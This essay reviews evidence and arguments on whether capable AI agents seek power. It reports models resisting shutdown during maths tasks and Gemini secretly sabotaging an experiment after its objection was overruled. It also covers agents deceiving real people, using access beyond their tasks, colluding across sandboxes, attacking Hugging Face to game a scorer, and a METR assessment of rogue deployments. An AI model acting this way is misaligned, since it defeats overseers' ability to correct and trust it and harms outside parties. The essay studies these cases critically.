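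The experiment therefore supports the claim that many models of 2025 would do serious harm if that appeared to be the only way to avoid failing. To turn this into a forecast, we would have to know how often agents will be in that position. Anthropic expects such situations to become more likely as companies use agents more widely, but its experiment wasn't designed to measure how likely they will be.

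### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would let people switch them off before they had finished a task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Partway through a list of maths problems, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway.

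In the most striking results that Thorstad (2026) highlights in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced the rate to 67 per cent, and telling it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other" reduced the rate to 2 per cent.

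Models were less likely to obey an explicit instruction not to interfere with the shutdown when researchers put it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when they put it in the user's message. In some conditions, a model interfered 97 per cent of the time despite the instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure. A model failed if it did anything other than go straight on to the shutdown, even if it only looked around first.

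| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown took priority over all else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. The researchers also used a language model to classify Gemini's written reasoning. In 89 per cent of the failures that remained after the simple warning, that reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

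Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they accept that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation. They conclude that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference, and that it shows a risk of accidents more clearly than a risk of models pursuing their own agenda.

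In another version, the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. This is evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but not against instrumental convergence, because the models no longer had a task that staying on would help them complete. LeCun had made the same point about a robot that has already delivered the coffee.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested instead that the models might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with their task but care more about explicit instructions. In that case, developers could prevent any particular bad shortcut by forbidding it, but they couldn't forbid them all. One of the researchers distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because being shut down would interrupt a particular task, from a general tendency towards self-preservation that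 comes from training. He thought the results fitted the narrow kind and gave no further evidence for the general kind. The commenter saw no real difference, arguing that a model that thinks harder will notice that the same means help with many more tasks.

The commenter is right that the general kind could grow out of the narrow kind. But an agent may notice that something would help and still not pursue it, as Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit makes clear. In this test, a clear instruction outweighed whatever reason the models had to stay on. We don't know whether an instruction would also be enough in a long project where an agent had much more to lose by being shut down.

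*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions instead of giving it conflicting instructions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old system with a better one except when the model itself is the old system.

Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's results don't show that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was only one task, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, and clearer instructions removed it. His point about Grok 4 holds only when the models were instructed to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted about nine times in ten. Thorstad finds that unsurprising, because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more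 than interrupt it.

Omohundro expected systems to resist being turned off unless somebody explicitly counteracted the tendency. An instruction that gives shutdown priority does that, so the results for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 fit his forecast quite well. They also make the forecast less frightening, since a sentence or two was usually enough to counteract the tendency.

### Apes and actors

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research of this kind more broadly. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed to go well until the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every exchange between a chimp called Nim and his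 trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a series of requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms of human intentions that the results don't justify. A well-known story about GPT-4 illustrates the problem with anecdotes. The model supposedly hired a worker online and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

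They compare the shutdown tests to instructing a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. A model that wavers between the desserts, they suggest, is doing much the same as one instructed both to finish its maths and to shut down, yet nobody would see the wavering over dessert as a threat to humanity. They also compare a model that blackmails someone in a fictional company to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't show what the actor would do offstage.

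Some of these criticisms fit the experiments better than others. Anthropic did include a control condition, and the models behaved well in it. Summerfield and colleagues noted that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies had yet been peer reviewed, but Palisade's has since appeared in a journal. The dessert comparison is a good reason not to describe the shutdown results as a survival instinct. It is a weaker reason not to worry about them, because an agent that is inconsistent about allowing its own shutdown can do more damage than one that is inconsistent about dessert. Similarly, a model with access to a real company's email can do harm even if it is only playing a part.

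Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take seriously the possibility that AI systems may scheme or threaten humanity. Their paper therefore weakens some of the support for the forecast without refuting it, and leaves the warning largely unaffected.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) follow up the blackmail study and address some of these concerns. They report how often each behaviour occurred, compare similar runs and consider whether a model suspected it was being tested. One scenario takes place in a fictional AI laboratory. The agent has objected on ethical grounds to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own states, and the project's leader has overruled the objection.

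Twelve models each went through this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and interfered openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 secretly sabotaged it once. The other ten models never did so in their 200 runs, although each interfered openly at least twice. That is encouraging, but 20 runs per model are too few to show that secret sabotage is rare. A model that secretly sabotaged the experiment 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not doing so in any of its 20 runs.

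Lynch and colleagues warn that they were searching for failures and had tailored the scenario to some models more than others. A model's low rate of misbehaviour may mean only that they didn't find the version most likely to cause it. They also note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. This is evidence that developers can correct a known problem, though models could improve on a published test without improving as much elsewhere.

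In the laboratory scenario, Gemini acted on a moral objection rather than to gain resources or survive. Thorstad had pointed out that an agent's other values might stop it from seeking power. But Gemini's moral values led it to override the people in charge, so values that compete with a desire for power won't necessarily keep an agent under control.

### What reinforcement learning did to one model

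Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so it might make instrumental goals more common. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) raised this possibility and introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that test whether a model will, for example, evade shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted actions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these tasks to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training.

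The study covered 16 checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. The developers first trained the model on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding, where a program can check the result. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

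| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Someone who tested the model only up to step 200 would have concluded that reinforcement learning made it worse. By the end, the rate was less than half what it had been after training on the example answers. A larger model from the same family also improved. Its rate fell from 35.5 per cent after training on the example answers to 22.4 per cent at the end, but the researchers didn't test it in between.

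These results are evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct maths or code gives it little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If so, we shouldn't expect the same result when developers reward agents for completing long, open-ended projects in which resources help.

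The measurements are also rough. The test covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show what the model would do with real tools. Some prompts invite bad behaviour, such as one that asks for any steps that "humans may not immediately notice". When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o 88 per cent of the time for the final model but only 55 per cent at step 200, so the height of the peak is particularly uncertain. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words. If later training made the model reason for longer, the limit could have cut off more of its answers. Alparslan and colleagues say that nobody should use their work as evidence that systems trained in this way are broadly safe.

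### Real people, real companies

In July 2026, two sets of agents took harmful actions outside the tests their evaluators had set. Nobody had written a fictional scenario about an executive's affair for them, so the criticism that researchers scripted the behaviour doesn't apply to these cases.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

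Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. We can't treat the nine Mythos runs as independent decisions, though, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Confusion explains some of this behaviour. In some runs, AISI had set the task up wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI had also given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

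AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task. They sought access and influence as means to that narrow end, and at least one was prepared to deceive strangers to get what it sought. This supports Goal Pursuit for hard tasks under permissive conditions. It doesn't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, where such filters are usually on, and AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

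The other incident was much larger. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

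Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents were guarding against a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

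The agents were mistaken about the scorer, but METR found that they recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. Their behaviour fits the narrow pursuit of a score better than a general desire for power.

It is still some of the best evidence for instrumental convergence. Agents with many different hacking tasks found the same means useful: allies, information, access to other systems and influence over whoever judged them. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to learn something useful to the group, although a number of them believed they had already spoiled their chances. However, these agents had different tasks but not very different final goals, since they were all trying to satisfy the same kind of scorer.

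About 58 per cent of the agents that communicated joined the attack, but if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 3.5 per cent of the total did. That total includes agents that never found the others and so never had to decide whether to join. The 58 per cent figure comes from a group in which agents were urging each other on and many had impossible tasks. We can't infer from either figure how a typical agent would usually behave.

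METR's account has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a "major warning shot" that might be the last. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which reposted it, a reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. Both could be right, because an agent that will do almost anything to complete its current task could cause a disaster without any lasting ambition.

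What the incident implies for future agents depends on what caused it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. If a few badly designed training tasks were responsible, developers might be able to fix the problem by removing them. But if agents learn to behave like this whenever developers reward them for persistence on hard tasks, the incident is much stronger evidence for the forecast.

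### No known attempt to gain lasting power

In its progress report for June 2026, METR (2026) wrote that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and it gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. The distinction between overreaching to complete a task and seeking long-term power also fits the July incidents.

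If capable agents generally wanted lasting power, we might expect to have seen some clumsy attempts to gain it by now. Agents have cheated in obvious ways, and they have often described what they were doing in their written reasoning. We have not seen similar evidence of longer-term ambitions, which is a reason to doubt that such ambitions are common in present systems.

*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found no clear case of full intentional power-seeking, and says this is probably because systems are not yet sophisticated enough, not because the theory is wrong. That may be true, but unless somebody says how sophisticated a system would have to be, the lack of cases cannot count against the forecast. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could organise hundreds of others over several days, so it is becoming harder to argue that agents are too simple to seek power.

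A better explanation is that they had little chance of success. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months. The companies could withdraw without explanation, and METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

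By Carlsmith's threshold, an agent willing to take over might still comply if its chance of success was low, and its behaviour would then look the same as that of an agent with no interest in power. The clean record is therefore better evidence about current agents than about agents that could expect to succeed. To learn about those, researchers would need tests in which an agent believes it could gain lasting power and get away with it.

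Such tests are hard to run because a capable agent may suspect that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. In the laboratory scenario that Lynch and colleagues used a year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test didn't obviously improve its behaviour. But if future models do behave better when they suspect a test, a thousand test runs without misbehaviour will be much weaker evidence of how they behave in real use than the same number of runs that they believed were real.

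## How much does defeating the forecast lower estimates of AI takeover?

If the critics are right that nobody has yet given a good argument for expecting capable agents to seek power by default, anyone whose estimate of AI takeover relied on that expectation should lower the estimate. How much they should lower it depends on whether the critics have shown the forecast to be false or only unsupported, and on how likely a takeover would be even if the forecast were false.

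### An invented case

Let F be the claim that capable misaligned agents seek power by default, and T the claim that an AI takeover happens. Then

P(T) = P(T | F) × P(F) + P(T | not F) × P(not F)

P(T | F) is the probability of a takeover if F is true, and P(T | not F) is the probability if F is false.

Imagine a forecaster who puts the first at 20 per cent and the second at 2 per cent. These numbers are pure invention, and so are the values of P(F) that follow. If she thinks F is as likely as not, her takeover estimate is

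0.20 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 11 per cent

Then she meets an undercutting objection that takes away her main argument for F. She lowers her probability for F to 20 per cent, which she thinks the rest of her evidence supports, and her takeover estimate drops to 5.6 per cent. If she instead meets a rebuttal that convinces her F has only a 2 per cent chance of being true, her takeover estimate drops to about 2.4 per cent.

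The rebuttal made F 25 times less likely but made takeover less than five times less likely. We can see why by rearranging the formula with her numbers:

P(T) = 0.02 + 0.18 × P(F)

No objection to F can bring her estimate below 2 per cent, because she thinks a takeover has that much chance of happening even if F is false. How far her estimate falls depends as much on this floor as on the quality of the objection. In the table, P(T | F) stays at 20 per cent and the floor varies.

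| Chance of takeover if F is false | Estimate when P(F) is 50% | When P(F) is 20% | When P(F) is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 11.0% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 10.2% |

Two people can accept the same rebuttal and lower their estimates by very different amounts. The person in the top row cuts hers by 96 per cent, and the person in the bottom row cuts hers by about a third. If they then disagree about whether the rebuttal was important, their disagreement is about the floor.

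### Takeover without a default tendency

The forecast is a claim about what capable agents do by default. Even if it is false, some agents might seek power because a company rewarded them for gaining money and influence or trained them carelessly, or because someone instructed them to seize control.

A takeover doesn't require most agents to seek power. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which contains one of the leading attempts to put numbers on the argument, asks only whether some deployed systems will do so. Suppose that people build 100 capable systems and each has a 2 per cent chance of seeking power on a large scale. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

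1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

The chances wouldn't be independent, since companies copy each other's methods. If all 100 systems would go wrong in the same circumstances, the probability of any trouble would fall back towards 2 per cent, but the trouble would be much worse.

To gain power, a lone power-seeker among 100 systems would have to get past people and perhaps the other 99 systems too. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", and says an AI might need secrecy, computing power, money and human helpers. He expects that by the time an AI tries this, the world will have much better ways of detecting and resisting it, some of them using AI. Ben Levinstein, one of the report's reviewers, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems. All this could put the floor well below 2 per cent.

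Levinstein also raised the possibility of humans voluntarily giving AI systems power. That isn't a takeover as defined here, because the AI systems don't seize the power. Someone who cares about any permanent loss of human control would need to add the probability of a voluntary handover to the floor, and might then find that the debate about instrumental convergence has little effect on her total.

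### Which critiques are rebuttals?

Most of the critiques so far undercut the forecast. One of the few that might rebut it is *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini.

| Critique | What it attacks | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gallow on randomly drawn desires | Predicting power-seeking without knowing the agent's goals | Undercuts F |
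| Thorstad on the power-seeking theorems | Moving from most permutations of rewards to what training produces | Undercuts F |
| Thorstad on how much power agents would pursue | Moving from some power-seeking to the disempowerment of humanity | Undercuts a high chance of takeover given F |
| Turner on his own theorems | Treating reward as what a trained agent wants | Undercuts F |
| Summerfield and colleagues on staged tests | The experimental evidence | Undercuts F |
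| LeCun on safeguards | The idea that competent people would build such agents without brakes | Lowers the chance of takeover given F, if he is right |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on language agents | The idea that agents will misread what people want | Might rebut F for one kind of agent |

Gallow's objection is in the row for objections that undercut F, although he concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. He rebuts a claim about agents whose desires we draw at random in a particular way. Developers don't choose an agent's desires at random, so refuting that claim removes one reason to believe F but doesn't show that F is false.

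Thorstad's point about how much power agents would pursue affects a different part of the formula, P(T | F). Our forecaster could still think F is as likely as not, but decide that most power-seeking would be modest, like an employee seeking a bigger budget. If she lowers P(T | F) from 20 to 5 per cent and changes nothing else, her takeover estimate falls from 11 to 3.5 per cent. That is a bigger drop than the undercutting objection to F produced, even though she still accepts the forecast of power-seeking.

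Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are built around a language model. According to Thorstad, they argue that language models have a good grasp of morality and so are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Tarsney reports their conclusion that language agents are easier to align reliably than reinforcement learning agents, and therefore less risky.

This argument has the form of a rebuttal, because it gives a positive reason to expect better behaviour. It would lower P(F) a lot if understanding what people want reliably made an agent do it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes that hard to believe, since METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway. The argument also relies on a comparison with reinforcement learning agents, but developers now use reinforcement learning to train the language models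 inside their agents. So the argument seems good against the old worry that a machine will take its instructions too literally, but much weaker against the worry that it will understand what people want and cheat anyway.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith first published his report in April 2021, while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It is about AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what power over people would do for them. Carlsmith estimates the probability that each of six premises will be true by 2070 if the premises before it are true.

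| Premise | Probability | Does instrumental convergence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | No |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes |
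| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Partly |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In a May 2022 note, he puts his overall estimate above 10 per cent but doesn't give new figures for the separate premises. He later cut the report to less than half its length for an Oxford University Press collection, keeping the six-step structure (*Shorter version of report on existential risk*).

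Thorstad says the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 appeal to instrumental convergence. The argument for premise 4 relies on the idea that power helps with many goals, and the argument for premise 3 on the idea that it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help with. He also thinks the later steps depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is why premise 5 is marked "partly" in the table.

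Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate is the product of the probabilities of its premises, so halving two of them divides it by four. If an objection to instrumental convergence halves the probability of premise 3 to 20 per cent and that of premise 4 to 32.5 per cent, the estimate falls to about 1.3 per cent.

But this probably counts the same objection twice. The 65 per cent for premise 4 is the probability that some systems do enormous damage, given that premise 3 is true. Premise 3 is that developers will find it much easier to build attractive systems that seek power than ones that don't, so it already includes most of what instrumental convergence was meant to establish. Carlsmith says that his figure for premise 4 goes up a lot once he takes premises 2 and 3 as given. His remaining doubts are mostly about things other than instrumental convergence: people may have learned from earlier misbehaviour,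 the systems may be too limited to do so much damage, and nobody wants to make a trillion-dollar mistake.

If the objection halves premise 3 and leaves premise 4 alone, the total is about 2.6 per cent.

Halving the probability of premise 3 may be too much, because Carlsmith's 40 per cent already allows for doubts like the critics'. He thought, for example, that training hard against power-seeking that developers can observe might help a lot.

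Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two covers scenarios such as someone deploying a system that doesn't even look attractive, or a less capable system seeking power. These scenarios still involve power-seeking, so a good objection to the forecast should lower their probability too. That means the extra isn't a floor in the sense of the invented case. Carlsmith says he would be a lot less worried if he learned that one of his premises was false, which suggests that his floor is low.

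The figures are also dated. If five more years of progress justify 95 per cent for premise 1, the total is 7.5 per cent with the other premises unchanged, and 3.8 per cent if the probability of premise 3 is halved.

### Warning shots

Carlsmith wrote in his report that if early agents lied to people, broke out of contained environments, got unauthorised access to resources or tampered with their rewards, it would be important evidence about how well existing techniques work. He called such cases warning shots. The incidents of July 2026 included deception and unauthorised access, so by his standard they should raise the estimate for premise 3.

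Warnings could also lower the probability of premise 4, since people frightened by them may be more careful. Carlsmith gives several reasons not to count on that. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may only hide it. For example, if developers penalise an agent for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some companies may also continue because they think the risk is lower than others do, or because they are willing to take it.

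He compares this with climate change, where emissions continued after scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. An anonymous reviewer thought the comparison misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build these systems. The reviewer has a fair point that fewer people would have to cooperate, but that is less reassuring if those few are racing each other.

### Multiplying six guesses

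Carlsmith warns that estimates of this kind can come out too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when judging the later ones, and so give the later ones too little probability. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the total. Someone who gives every premise 80 per cent gets 26 per cent from six premises and 7 per cent from twelve, even if the twelve are just the six each split in two. Since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, he treats the result as a lower bound.

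Nate Soares, another reviewer, thought the argument was backwards and that survival is what requires many things to go right. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly objected to the report's framing of the question as whether we avoid a catastrophe, rather than whether we reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing might systematically lower estimates.

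These complaints could justify a higher total estimate, but they don't restore the support that an objection to instrumental convergence removes. If survival requires agents that don't seek power, the difficulty of building them still matters.

Carlsmith also has doubts that point toward a lower estimate. The whole story strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He adds that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it.

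### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews, and many of the reviewers gave their own figures for the premises. In 2023 it also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The table shows a selection of these figures as percentages, with the superforecasters' aggregated medians in the last row.

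| | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Great damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
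| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

The overall estimate isn't always the product of the estimates for each stage. Daniel Kokotajlo's six stage estimates multiply to about 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. He was one of the reviewers who worried that splitting an argument into stages makes estimates too low. The superforecasters' median estimates for the stages multiply to 0.2 per cent, while their median overall estimate was 1 per cent. These can differ because the product of a group's medians needn't equal the median of its members' overall estimates.

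Ben Garfinkel was sceptical of the instrumental convergence hypothesis as Carlsmith's report stated it, and thought it might be easy in practice to select for agents that don't seek power. If Carlsmith adopted Garfinkel's 15 per cent for premise 3 and kept his own other figures, his total would fall from 5 to about 1.9 per cent. The rest of the gap between their totals comes from other premises, especially the one about how soon people will be able to build such systems.

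Tarsney gave premise 3 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, but his overall estimate was lower because he was more optimistic about avoiding great damage and less sure that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He thought it plausible that in some disempowerment scenarios, humans should have empowered the systems but didn't.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises. Combining their figures for those three with his for the last three gives about 10 per cent, twice his estimate, while combining his first three with their last three gives about 0.1 per cent. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from the last three premises, which concern what happens after developers have found alignment hard, and mostly from their doubt that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Even a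 complete refutation of the argument for premise 3 would not affect the main reason these forecasters were less worried.

Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to defer to them on long-term questions, where their record is less informative.

Thorstad's overall estimate is about a 250,000th of Carlsmith's. Changing only premise 3 to his 0.1 per cent would reduce Carlsmith's estimate by a factor of 400. According to the summary of his review, Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. That is an undercutting complaint, and the lack of an argument for a claim doesn't usually justify 99.9 per cent confidence that the claim is false.

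He could defend the figure by starting from a very low probability and saying that nobody has given him a reason to raise it. If AI systems are as unlikely as people to want total control over humanity, 0.1 per cent may even be too high. But this rebuttal relies on a comparison with human beings, which needs its own defence because training a model to complete tasks isn't much like bringing up a child.

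Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the original power-seeking theorem, also went through the premises. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 per cent before looking at Carlsmith's figures, and later thought that about 4 per cent was more accurate. He called the difference tiny relative to the uncertainty.

### Sceptics at 0.12 per cent

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

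Neither group changed its view much after hearing the other's arguments, according to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024). They still disagreed mainly about the long-term future of AI and which side had the burden of proof.

The formula helps explain why an argument about power-seeking alone couldn't have made them agree. With the invented conditional probabilities from earlier, the estimate can't fall below 2 per cent, whatever the value of P(F). A sceptic who arrives at 0.12 per cent must therefore think takeover is very unlikely whether or not agents seek power by default. Suppose he gives F a 2 per cent chance, and takeover a 5 per cent chance if F is true. Together these contribute 0.1 percentage points to his estimate, so he must give takeover only about a 0.02 per cent chance if F is false.

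Even if the concerned group lost the argument about F, their estimate could still be far above his. To go from 20 per cent to 0.12 per cent, they would also have to accept his view of the floor, and critiques of instrumental convergence give them little reason to do that.

### When only the warning is left

Someone who gives up the forecast but keeps the warning thinks only that nobody can rule out power-seeking with enough confidence, so she has no value of P(F) to put into the formula.

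If she means only that F is possible, P(F) could be anything from zero, or arbitrarily close to it, up to one. With a 20 per cent chance of takeover given F and a 2 per cent chance without it, her takeover estimate could then be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. The lower end is above zero only because of the 2 per cent figure, which was invented and itself needs evidence. If she can say only that takeover without F is possible too, with a chance somewhere between 0 and 2 per cent, her estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent.

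Suppose she strengthens the warning by saying that the evidence doesn't entitle anyone to be more than 90 per cent confident that F is false. Then the top of a reasonable interval for P(F) must be at least 10 per cent, but the bottom can still be zero. If she also has evidence that F is no more than 30 per cent likely, her takeover estimate runs from 0 to 7.4 per cent.

The middle of such an interval, in this case 3.7 per cent, depends on where the ends happened to fall, and one end was there only because she had no evidence to move it, so the middle shouldn't be presented as an estimate. Similarly, someone who has no idea whether a parcel contains a snake has not learned that the probability is 50 per cent. What to do with an interval that starts at zero is a question about precaution, which an invented figure can't settle.

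### Where the warning got its credibility

A sceptic can make the stronger argument that people could always say some new machine might turn on them, and nobody took much notice. They began to take the warning about AI seriously because writers like Omohundro and Bostrom gave them a reason to expect power-seeking. If that reason was bad, the sceptic says, we should again treat the warning as just one of many possibilities that nobody can rule out.

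Imagine a village that starts locking up its sheep because a hunter has found wolf tracks. A week later, the hunter admits the tracks came from a dog. There might still be a wolf, but that isn't enough reason to keep the sheep locked up, because there might have been one before the hunter found the tracks too, and everyone thought it was fine to leave the sheep out then.

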